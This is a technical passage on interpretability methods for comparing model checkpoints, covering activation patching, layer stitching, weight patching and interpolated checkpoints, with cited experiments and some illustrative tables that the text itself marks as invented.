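### Changes that work only together

Fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and a change in one layer may need a change in another. Suppose the base model has a margin of −2 and the trained model 4. We cut both models at the same layer and combine the early half of one with the late half of the other. Three invented cases show what can happen:

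| Case | Both halves base | Early half trained | Late half trained | Both halves trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changes add up | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Each change needs the other | −2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Either change is enough | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second case, patching the trained model's state into the base model at the cut has no effect, even though the behaviour depends on the early change. In the third, patching the base state into the trained model has no effect, even though the early change could produce the whole behaviour by itself. Patching a site can therefore have no effect by itself in one direction and a complete effect in the other.

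Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this dependence in real models. Let Y(B, T) be the margin when the base model's early state enters the trained model's late layers, and likewise for the other combinations. Swapping in the trained late layers has one effect on the base state and another on the trained state:

Δ_B = Y(B, T) − Y(B, B)

Δ_T = Y(T, T) − Y(T, B)

C = Δ_T − Δ_B

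C is a difference in differences and is unrelated to the change-relative score. It is 0, 6 and −6 in the three cases above. A positive C means that the late layers' change has a larger effect when it follows the early layers' change from the same training.

C also explains why the two directions of a patch can disagree. If a patch replaces the states at every position, and all four runs use the same final normalisation and unembedding, then

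share removed − share restored = C / [Y(T, T) − Y(B, B)]

The share removed is how much of the gap disappears when we patch base states into the trained model, and the share restored is how much of the gap closes when we patch trained states into the base model. In the second case, the share removed is 100%, the share restored is 0%, and C divided by the gap is 6/6, or 1.

Zhou compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, splitting each model into early and late layers at about 60% of its depth. Both versions continued the same prompt until their top tokens first differed. Y was the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token. On average, the tuned late layers raised Y by 0.76 when they received the base model's hidden state and by 2.44 when they received the tuned model's. The difference, C, was 1.68 and was positive in all five pairs. More than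 two thirds of the late layers' effect in the tuned model therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers.

The interaction was largest, at about 1.80, when the cut was at half depth. It fell to 0.34 when only the final block came after the cut. Both figures are from points where the two models had just begun to disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, is an exception. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.43 when given the base model's hidden state and by 3.28 when given their own model's, so C was close to zero and the change barely depended on the early layers. The change was also larger than the average across the five pairs. We therefore can't tell from the size of a late layer's effect in the trained model whether that effect would persist in the base model.

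Zhou also fine-tuned models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One group of models was told which format to use in ordinary words, and the other in invented codes. The codes raised C by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B, and C rose in all six pairs of runs. C itself was negative in five of the six Llama runs. Two models that start from the same weights and learn the same answers can therefore still respond differently to the same patch.

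### Where post-training changed a judgement

Laubrock's experiments show how difficult these interactions make it to locate a change. Fine-tuning removed Apertus's modest ability to tell human from AI textbook summaries, and stitching its base and fine-tuned checkpoints together gave these results:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
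| First 8 base | 24 fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 fine-tuned | 24 base | −0.50 |
| First 1 fine-tuned | 31 base | 0.73 |

The ability appears to depend on the first eight layers, since hybrids have it or lack it depending on which checkpoint supplies them. The last row complicates this, because a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom of the base model produced a better judge than either checkpoint. Stitching doesn't disturb every judgement. On a set of factual statements that both checkpoints judged about equally well, no Apertus hybrid scored more than 0.02 outside the range of the two checkpoints it was built from. But the textbook judgements were close to chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts.

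Patching at layer 16 seemed to give a different answer. Exchanging the states of the text changed almost nothing, but exchanging those of the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole difference between the models. The effect overshot in one direction, where the fine-tuned model's states lowered the base model's result to −0.42.

The two results are compatible. Stitching exchanges weights, and patching exchanges the states those weights have produced so far. The early layers may change what later positions collect from the text, and by layer 16 those positions already contain the result. Laubrock points out that patching the positions after the text transfers everything they have collected from the layers below. Such a patch shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at that depth, but not which computation produced it.

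Which layers mattered also depended on the behaviour. Fine-tuning raised Apertus's d′ on negated statements from −0.87 to 4.15. Replacing the first eight layers of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model left d′ at 4.15, but replacing the first 12 lowered it to 1.33, and the first 16 to −0.94. The layers that mattered most for this judgement were therefore above the first eight. In the same two checkpoints, the first eight layers had determined the outcome for the textbook summaries.

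### One state that recovered 78% of a gain

Gautam and colleagues reported much simpler results in a study of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading addition as it would to the same prompt without it. In these tests, the addition suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. One version of the training directly trains for similarity by penalising the squared difference between the hidden states for the two prompts.

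At layer 26 of 34, patching a single hidden state from a version of Gemma 3 4B trained in this way into the original model recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. The hidden state came from the last token of the prompt. Patching at layers 22 to 32 gave the best results, and early layers recovered very little.

This can be reconciled with Zhou's interactions. A state at layer 26 contains the effects of the trained layers below it, including whatever they passed on from earlier positions. Only a few layers remain above it, and Zhou's interaction was also weakest near the top. The result is good evidence that most of what the training added had reached the final position by three quarters of the way up. It doesn't show that training made the difference at layer 26, or that the same patch would be enough for a long answer.

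The 78% is probably also somewhat inflated. Gautam and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, so the patch could turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse. The figure is also the best result from a sweep over layers, and they don't report testing that layer on new questions.

In another experiment, they added a vector at one site, recorded how it shifted the residual stream at later layers, and then subtracted that shift at a single later layer. This removed nearly all of the vector's effect, whichever layer they chose, and they conclude that the residual stream transmits the effect. The result was almost guaranteed, because everything a layer passes upwards at a position goes through the residual stream. If we subtract the entire shift at every position it has reached, the layers above receive exactly what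 they would have received without the vector. The test would therefore give the same answer at any layer, so it can't be used to choose a layer.

### Where a change takes effect and which weights cause it

A good site for patching is not necessarily a good site for changing a model's weights. The best-known evidence is *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023), which found that causal tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer was best to edit. Researchers at the time used causal tracing to locate facts. They damaged a prompt's representation, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Edits often worked well in layers other than the one tracing identified. Jiang cites this result as a precedent for the gap between the layer where probing peaks and the layer where deletion peaks.

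Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation for the disagreement. A small edit to one layer's weights can act like a patch along a single direction, so it may change the answer through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact. On this view, an edit's success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact. The disagreement is also less surprising because where a difference in the states affects the output is a separate question from which weights produced that difference.

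Suppose fine-tuning changes one neuron in layer 3 so that it detects an instruction, and an attention head in layer 10 copies that signal to the final token. Patching the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model produces the behaviour, because the output contains the new signal. Replacing the head's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models, but replacing the neuron's weights would produce the behaviour.

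*Weight Patching* turns this into a method. It keeps the prompt fixed, copies the weights of one component c from the specialised model into the base model, and calculates

E(c) = average of [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

This is the recovery formula with weights in place of hidden states. A component is one attention head or one neuron. There are too many neurons to run every replacement, so the method estimates each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient of F with respect to that weight and adding up the products. To compare weights with activations as sites for patching, the method also patches each component's activations and scores the results with the same F.

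The application is instruction following. The first token is weak evidence of whether a model will keep to an instruction, so F is an internal similarity score. The researchers averaged the difference between the specialised model's hidden states with and without an instruction, at the layer where steering with this difference worked best. F measures how closely a model's hidden state at that layer matches the direction of this average difference.

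They found that the roles of the model's components divided roughly by depth. The weights that did most to restore the direction were in early layers, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on the signal, and later components turned it into text. This broadly agrees with Laubrock's results for the textbook summaries, where early weights carried a difference that was later found by patching at other positions.

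The choice of F limits what the scores can show. A component could restore the direction without restoring the behaviour, the usual risk with a similarity score. Components after the chosen layer cannot affect the state there, so the researchers judged them by KL divergence instead. The method also scores one component at a time, so it would miss changes that only work together. Some evidence from outside the measure supports the scores. When the researchers used them to decide how to merge specialised models, they got the best average performance of the merging methods they compared.

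### Choosing components for long responses

Some behaviours, such as writing in verse, are spread over a whole response and may not show in its first word. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) searches for the components that control such behaviours, using pairs of prompts and long responses that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose, or refusing and complying. It estimates how strongly each component, such as an attention head, carries the contrast between the two responses, then uses the strongest ones for steering.

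In tests on refusal, flattery of the user and writing style in three models, choosing heads with this method worked better than choosing them with probes when only a few could be steered. How well a probe could decode the behaviour from a head was therefore again the weaker criterion for choosing heads.

Scoring complete responses brings back the problems of using supplied text. Pairing responses of similar length, or scoring per token, would reduce the effect of length on the margin. But a component can make a supplied poem more likely without making the model write one, so the final test should use new prompts and text the model generates itself.

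## Why comparing the first and last checkpoints can miss where intermediate changes act

Researchers usually look for a site, meaning the layer and position to patch, by comparing a model before and after training. To study the checkpoints in between, they can search again at each one or reuse the site from the finished model. Reusing it takes far less compute, but it works only if the behaviour depends on the same site throughout training.

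### Recovery as training proceeds

Let t be the training step, from 0 at the first checkpoint to T at the last. The recovery at site s is then

R(s, t) = [m(s, t) − m(0)] / [m(t) − m(0)]

Here m(0) and m(t) are the margins of the first checkpoint and of checkpoint t, and m(s, t) is the first checkpoint's margin after we patch in checkpoint t's hidden state at site s. An endpoint contrast measures only R(s, T) and uses those values to choose a site. The values depend only on the weights at steps 0 and T, so they would be the same whatever the weights had been in between.

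Here are some invented recoveries from patching one token in the middle of a prompt:

| Layer | Midway through training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Attention could produce this pattern. Suppose that midway through training, a head in layer 12 copies the token's information to the final position. A patch at layer 8 can change what the head copies, but a patch at layer 20 comes after the copying and is mostly too late to matter. With further training, the model learns to process the token further in layers 9 to 20, and heads after layer 20 read the result, so layer 20 becomes the better site to patch.

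Comparing the endpoints would lead a researcher to choose layer 20, where even the real midway state recovers only 0.2. A reconstruction that achieves 90% of this ceiling would recover 0.18 and one that achieves 50% would recover 0.10, a difference that would be hard to detect. At layer 8, the same percentages would give 0.72 and 0.40. If a researcher had to use one site for both checkpoints, layer 8 would be safer, because its ceiling is at least 0.4 at both.

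### Different paths to similar endpoints

Two training runs can start and end with the same weights but change them in a different order. Suppose the margin gained in training is the sum of what layers 8 and 20 add to it, and each patch replaces one layer's update:

| Checkpoint | Added by layer 8 | Added by layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, both runs | 0 | 0 |
| Midway, run A | 1 | 0 |
| Midway, run B | 0 | 1 |
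| End, both runs | 1 | 3 |

At the last checkpoint, patching layer 8 recovers 25% of the gain and patching layer 20 recovers 75%, in both runs. Midway, patching layer 8 recovers all of the gain in run A and none of it in run B. A third layer could add 2 midway and return to 0 by the end, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show that it had ever mattered.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, observed a temporary change of this kind when they fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the character error rate (roughly, wrong characters as a share of the correct text's length) rose sharply within the first few of 391 weight updates. In two of the models it then fell quickly, and training succeeded. The severity of the disturbance was barely visible in the loss.

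To locate the disturbance, they stitched early checkpoints to the pretrained model at every layer and in both directions, then measured errors in the joined models' text. For the third model, they used a run with a lower learning rate, from which it did recover. The depth of the worst mismatch varied between models and between training steps of the same model. By step 10, while the models were recovering, the mismatch was generally smaller and more even across depth. Comparing only the pretrained and final models would miss these intermediate changes.

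A bad fit at one depth doesn't prove that the layers there caused the collapse, because the effect of a change in late layers can depend on a change in earlier ones, as Zhou's experiments with instruction-tuned models showed. Stitching exchanges weights rather than hidden states, so these results don't identify a hidden state to patch.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training path deliberately. For each of two models, they trained a new copy that at first followed scaled versions of the first copy's weight updates, then gradually switched to its own updates and trained normally after step 70. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the new copies avoided the early jump in errors. However, their errors on standard Mandarin, which the dialect training had made worse in the first copies, still rose later towards the first copies' level. Runs that ended with similar damage to their standard Mandarin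 had therefore passed through very different intermediate models.

### A state that harms the answer early and supports it later

The first checkpoint of a pretraining run has random weights, so we would learn little by patching a trained state into it. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) instead patches between two prompts within each checkpoint of the Pythia models and compares the effects across training. Its main task is the one Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2, in which a sentence names Mary once and John twice and should continue with "Mary". The margin is the logit of the name that appears once minus that of the repeated name.

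For a period early in pretraining, the models tend to rank the wrong name above the right one. At step 2000, Pythia-160M ranked the right name higher in only 31.7% of cases, with an average margin of −0.753, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. By the last checkpoint, step 143,000, the margin had risen to 3.790. Nine other runs of the same size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had a similar dip.

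Dahiya and Blondin replaced the hidden state at the second mention of the repeated name with the state from a sentence that has a different name there. This raised the margin by 0.953 at step 2000 but lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. The model's own state at that position was therefore making the answer worse at step 2000, but by the end of training the answer depended on it.

The same reversal appeared in a number task. Each prompt gives the year a war began, such as 1723, and stops after the first two digits of the year it ended, so the model should continue with a number above 23. The patch replaced the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year.

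| Task and model | Effect of the patch early in training | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, Pythia-160M | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| Numbers, Pythia-410M | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| Numbers, Pythia-1B | +0.319 | −0.732 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Names, Pythia-6.9B | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Names, Pythia-12B | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| Names, OLMo-1B | +0.045 | −5.137 |

The two tasks use different scores, so only their signs can be compared. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, the sign for the name task also reversed in the 160M, 410M and 1B models. A reversal doesn't require below-chance accuracy, since Pythia-410M was already right on 55.3% of the number prompts at the early checkpoint.

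Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects on Pythia-160M as the states from another sentence (+0.920 and −4.126). The patch therefore seems to have worked by removing what the state contained rather than by supplying something better. At step 2000, even a worthless reconstruction inserted at this position would make the model more accurate, so it would score well on a test that counted right answers. Comparing the result with the donor's own margin of −0.753, which favours the wrong name, avoids this problem because a faithful copy should reproduce that margin.

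Dahiya and Blondin patched the same layers at both checkpoints (3 to 5 in Pythia-160M), so they showed that a site's role reversed, not that the best layer moved. But the reversal was specific to the position. Random vectors at the first mention of the repeated name raised the margin by about 2.1 at both checkpoints. Random vectors at the other name, or at the token just after the first mention, lowered it at both checkpoints.

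### Tracing a component back from the end

The same experiments included a choice of component like the one an endpoint contrast would produce. In the final model, the researchers replaced each attention head's output with its average and selected the head whose replacement lowered the margin most. In Pythia-160M this was a head in layer 8 that attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. They then followed the same head back through training:

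| Step | Share of attention on the second mention | Direct contribution to the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At step 2000, when the model was most often wrong, this head did almost nothing. Other heads copied the repeated name to the output. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the margin by 0.804. Someone who studied only the head from the final model would have missed what caused the errors.

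Attention and direct contributions describe the head but do not test its causal effect. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, replacing the head selected at the end of each run lowered the final margin by 1.9 and 1.5. Replacing the same heads at step 1500 changed the margin by only about 0.002. The selected head differed between the two runs, so a site chosen in one run may not suit another.

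When Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's weights from the final model into the early checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, the margin still moved 35% of the way to its final value in Pythia-160M, 68% in 410M and 41% in 1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads moved it by at most 11%.

Patching in the head's final output instead of its weights raised the early margin by 0.583 in Pythia-160M and 0.752 in 410M, or about 13% and 20% of the gap. Patching in a control head's output of similar length changed the margin by +0.013 and −0.351. Comparing the first and last checkpoints can therefore identify where patching moves an early checkpoint towards the final behaviour without identifying what produces the early checkpoint's own answers.

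### Latent reasoning along a training run

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, studied models that reason in hidden states instead of written steps. In the COCONUT method, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. Every five epochs, training replaces one more written step with one of these latent states. The main task, ProsQA, describes a network in words and asks which of two items is reachable from a starting point.

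Between epochs 11 and 20, a GPT-2 model became more accurate, but its answers depended less on the connections that should determine them. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. The researchers also edited the connections so that the other answer became correct. Among the original questions the model answered correctly, the share on which it switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

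A second method, CODI, uses six latent states from the start of training. Its model followed fewer than 1% of the edits at every measured checkpoint up to epoch 18. At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, the COCONUT model followed 16.6% of the edits and the CODI model followed 3.8%. Both shares are low, but only the COCONUT model had been able to follow the edits earlier in training.

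Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent states with zeros, averages or random noise at each checkpoint. In both GPT-2 models, fewer and fewer answers changed as a result, and by late training hardly any did. For COCONUT, they measured how much noise lowered the margin for the model's answer just before and after the third written step was replaced, and again near the end:

| Examples | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
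|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped following the edit, original question | 1.87 | 2.38 | 0.20 |
| Stopped following the edit, edited question | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Kept following the edit, edited question | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Never followed the edit, edited question | 2.31 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

At epoch 16, the latent states had become more important for some questions and less important for others. Comparing only epochs 15 and 48 misses this, because those values suggest the same steady decline in every row. The groups contain only 37 to 68 examples, so the exact values are uncertain. Noise also had less effect on the examples that kept following the edit, so the decline alone can't explain why the others stopped.

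The direction of the trend also depended on the form of the answer. As training went on, noise changed fewer answers in models trained on GSM8K mathematics problems with two answer options, but more in models that had to produce the number themselves. The models were trained separately, so other differences between them may have contributed.

In another test, delaying the replacement of the third written step by six epochs also delayed the loss of responsiveness by six epochs. Two runs at the same training step can therefore be at different stages of the same change. None of these tests compared layers, but they show that the importance of a set of hidden states can rise and fall between checkpoints with similar accuracy.

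### Noise when the gap is small

Searching for a site at every checkpoint is difficult because the behaviour is often weak midway through training, and small gaps make recovery estimates unstable. An error of 0.2 logits in a patched margin is 5% of a final gap of 4 but 40% of a midway gap of 0.5. Reducing the midway error to 5% would take about 64 times as many independent prompts, because the error must be eight times smaller.

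Comparing two sites is harder still, because independent errors of 0.2 logits at each site give an error of about 0.28 logits in the difference between them, or 0.57 on the recovery scale. In the earlier example, layer 8's recovery score midway was 0.6 higher than layer 20's, a difference that would barely stand out from the noise. Testing both sites on the same prompts helps, because errors that affect both patches equally cancel out.

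Recovery is the shift in logits divided by the gap, and the gap is the same for every site within a checkpoint. Researchers can therefore rank a checkpoint's sites by the shift alone, and an error in the gap won't affect the ranking unless it gives the gap the wrong sign. Noise in the shifts can still change which site ranks first. If several sites are about equally good, the apparent best one will vary between checkpoints even if their true effects don't. To show convincingly that the best site has moved, researchers need to find that the midway checkpoint's best site beats the final checkpoint's best site when both are tested at the midway checkpoint on new prompts.

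The gap can also fall to zero while the model is changing. Pythia-160M's preference between the names begins near chance, shifts towards the wrong name and then recovers, so its margin must pass its starting value again on the way up. At that point, the recovery formula divides by zero if the first checkpoint is the receiver. Using the previous or the final checkpoint instead would avoid this.

Other readouts may show no gap. At step 2000, Pythia-160M's top-ranked token was neither of the two names on 98.67% of prompts. The margin shows a clear preference for the wrong name, but counting correct names in the generated text could hardly distinguish this checkpoint from one with no preference.

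### Where the final site may be enough

In reinforcement learning, one late site could work for the whole run. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the original model. For each layer they studied, they trained one sparse autoencoder on hidden states pooled from all the checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction at every step.

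At layer 27 of 28, the features changed smoothly, and about ten of them accounted for most of the change. The largest shift in any feature's average activation between the first and last checkpoints grew towards the output:

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The features that became stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Du and colleagues added these features' directions to the original model at layer 27. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. This is about 114% of the gain from training, although the paper's abstract gives around 80%. Accuracy regardless of format rose much less, from 27.5% to 33.3%, compared with 30.8% for the trained model.

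This is good evidence that a late site can reproduce the change in formatting. It is weaker evidence that the site stayed the same during training, because the comparison between layers uses only the first and last checkpoints. It would miss a shift that appeared at layer 6 after the first checkpoint and disappeared before the last one. The steering result is also for layer 27 only, so it doesn't show that an earlier layer would have worked less well.

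The checkpoints may also have been saved too late to capture most of the intermediate changes. Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened before step 50, the first checkpoint after the original model. Nearly all the later checkpoints would then resemble the final one, and almost any site would look stable.

Reasoning seems to have developed differently from formatting. Removing a separate group of features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, regardless of format, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Setting the same features to a target strength in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. Du and colleagues think these features depend on a computation that the model sustains as it writes. Reasoning also improved more slowly than formatting, so a site that suits patching the formatting change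 may not suit patching the reasoning change.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had even less success with patching. The study covers three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Linear probes decoded the carried digits in addition problems about equally well in the first and last checkpoints. Dalton then patched between pairs of problems in which the carry into one column differed. In none of 64 pairs did replacing the states of eight tokens at layer 27 produce the complete answer expected from the new carry. A method that learns which part of the state to exchange succeeded in 1.6% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 12.5% after reinforcement learning.

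These patches moved states between problems, not between checkpoints, so they don't show whether a later checkpoint's states would help an earlier one. Dalton did exchange written reasoning between the checkpoints. All three gave more correct answers with reasoning written by the final checkpoint than with reasoning from either of the others. Some of what reinforcement learning changed therefore affected the answers through the text. A patch scored only on the next token could miss such a change at every layer.

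### Stand-ins for missing checkpoints

Developers often release only the first and last checkpoints of a run. A researcher can make stand-ins for the missing ones by interpolating either the weights or the hidden states for the same prompt:

W(α) = (1 − α) W(0) + α W(T)

h(α) = (1 − α) h(0) + α h(T)

Here α runs from 0 to 1. Both formulas follow a straight line between the endpoints, which training need not do.

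In the earlier example of runs A and B, suppose that each layer's contribution is proportional to its change in weights. Halfway along the line, layer 8 adds 0.5 to the margin and layer 20 adds 1.5. Patching them recovers 25% and 75%, the same shares as at the end and at every other point on the line. The stand-ins therefore only repeat the endpoint contrast, and don't show that layer 8 accounted for the whole gain in the margin midway through run A.

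Real networks aren't linear in their weights, so the shares would vary along the line. But this variation need not match the order in which training changed the layers. Suppose the margin is the product of two weights that both go from 0 to 2. The stand-in halfway along the line has a margin of 1 × 1 = 1, but a run that finished training one weight before starting on the other would have a margin of 2 × 0 = 0 at its halfway point.

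Interpolated hidden states miss any component that appears midway and later disappears. Here is an example with three coordinates:

| Hidden state | Value |
|---|---|
| First checkpoint | (10, 0, 0) |
| Last checkpoint | (10, 2, 0) |
| Real midway checkpoint | (10, 1, 1) |
| Halfway interpolation | (10, 1, 0) |

The interpolated state has a cosine of 0.995 with the real midway state, but its change-relative score is 0.5. No value of α improves on this, because the third coordinate is zero along the whole line. If the midway behaviour depends on that coordinate, inserting the interpolated state recovers none of that behaviour.

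Even when the path is straight, the speed along it may vary. If 86% of a change happens in the first 50 of 600 steps, an interpolated state that moves at a constant rate has made only 8% of the change by step 50. Interpolation can also fail to reproduce behaviour that is worse midway than at either end, such as Pythia's preference for the wrong name or the collapse in speech recognition, because with a linear readout an interpolated state's margin always lies between those of the two endpoints.

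Interpolated weights can still be useful for other purposes. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate what proportion of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several categories. At 15 points between the original and fine-tuned weights, it measured how strongly training on sample texts from each category would push the model towards its final weights. A small network then converted these measurements into proportions. For BERT, the average error was 0.047 with linearly interpolated weights and 0.074 with the real intermediate checkpoints.

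Close resemblance to the real checkpoints can't explain why the interpolated models did better than them, since a perfect match would only have equalled their results. Interpolation may have helped because the direction towards the final weights is the same at every point on a straight line, whereas it changes during a real training run. Success at this task is therefore no evidence that interpolated models have the same hidden states as the real checkpoints or respond to patches at the same sites.

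### Choosing and testing a site at each checkpoint

None of the experiments in this section inserted a predicted or reconstructed state of an intermediate checkpoint and then measured logits, text and reward. Dahiya and Blondin's patch of a final head's output into an early checkpoint comes closest, but the output was real and they measured only logits. A full test could proceed as follows:

1. Save checkpoints often where the behaviour changes quickly. Speech recognition collapsed and began to recover within about ten updates, so checkpoints 100 updates apart would have missed it.
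2. Measure the margin, the generated text and the reward at every checkpoint. Set a minimum gap in advance, and report shifts without dividing where the gap is smaller.
3. Run the same site search at each checkpoint on the selection prompts, with the same rule for choosing a site. Call the chosen site s(t).
4. On the test prompts, patch in every checkpoint's real states at every chosen site.
5. Calculate how much recovery the endpoint choice loses at each checkpoint, with an interval from resampling the prompts:

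   L(t) = R(s(t), t) − R(s(T), t)

6. Repeat the patches with random vectors of the same length, and with the final checkpoint's states in place of checkpoint t's.
7. Insert the constructed states at s(t) and compare each readout with the ceiling from the real state.

In the example with layers 8 and 20, L is 0.6 midway and 0 at the end. If the interval for L is narrow and includes zero at every checkpoint, the final site is good enough for the whole run. A wide interval means only that the test had too few prompts.

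The comparison in step 4 adds little computation. With ten checkpoints and 1,920 candidate sites, the searches take 19,200 patches per prompt, while testing ten chosen sites at ten checkpoints takes 100.

The final checkpoint's states are an important control because a method for predicting intermediate states can score high on similarity by copying the final state or the base state. If, at a given site, the final states recover as much of checkpoint t's behaviour as checkpoint t's own states do, high recovery there doesn't show that the method has predicted anything specific to checkpoint t.
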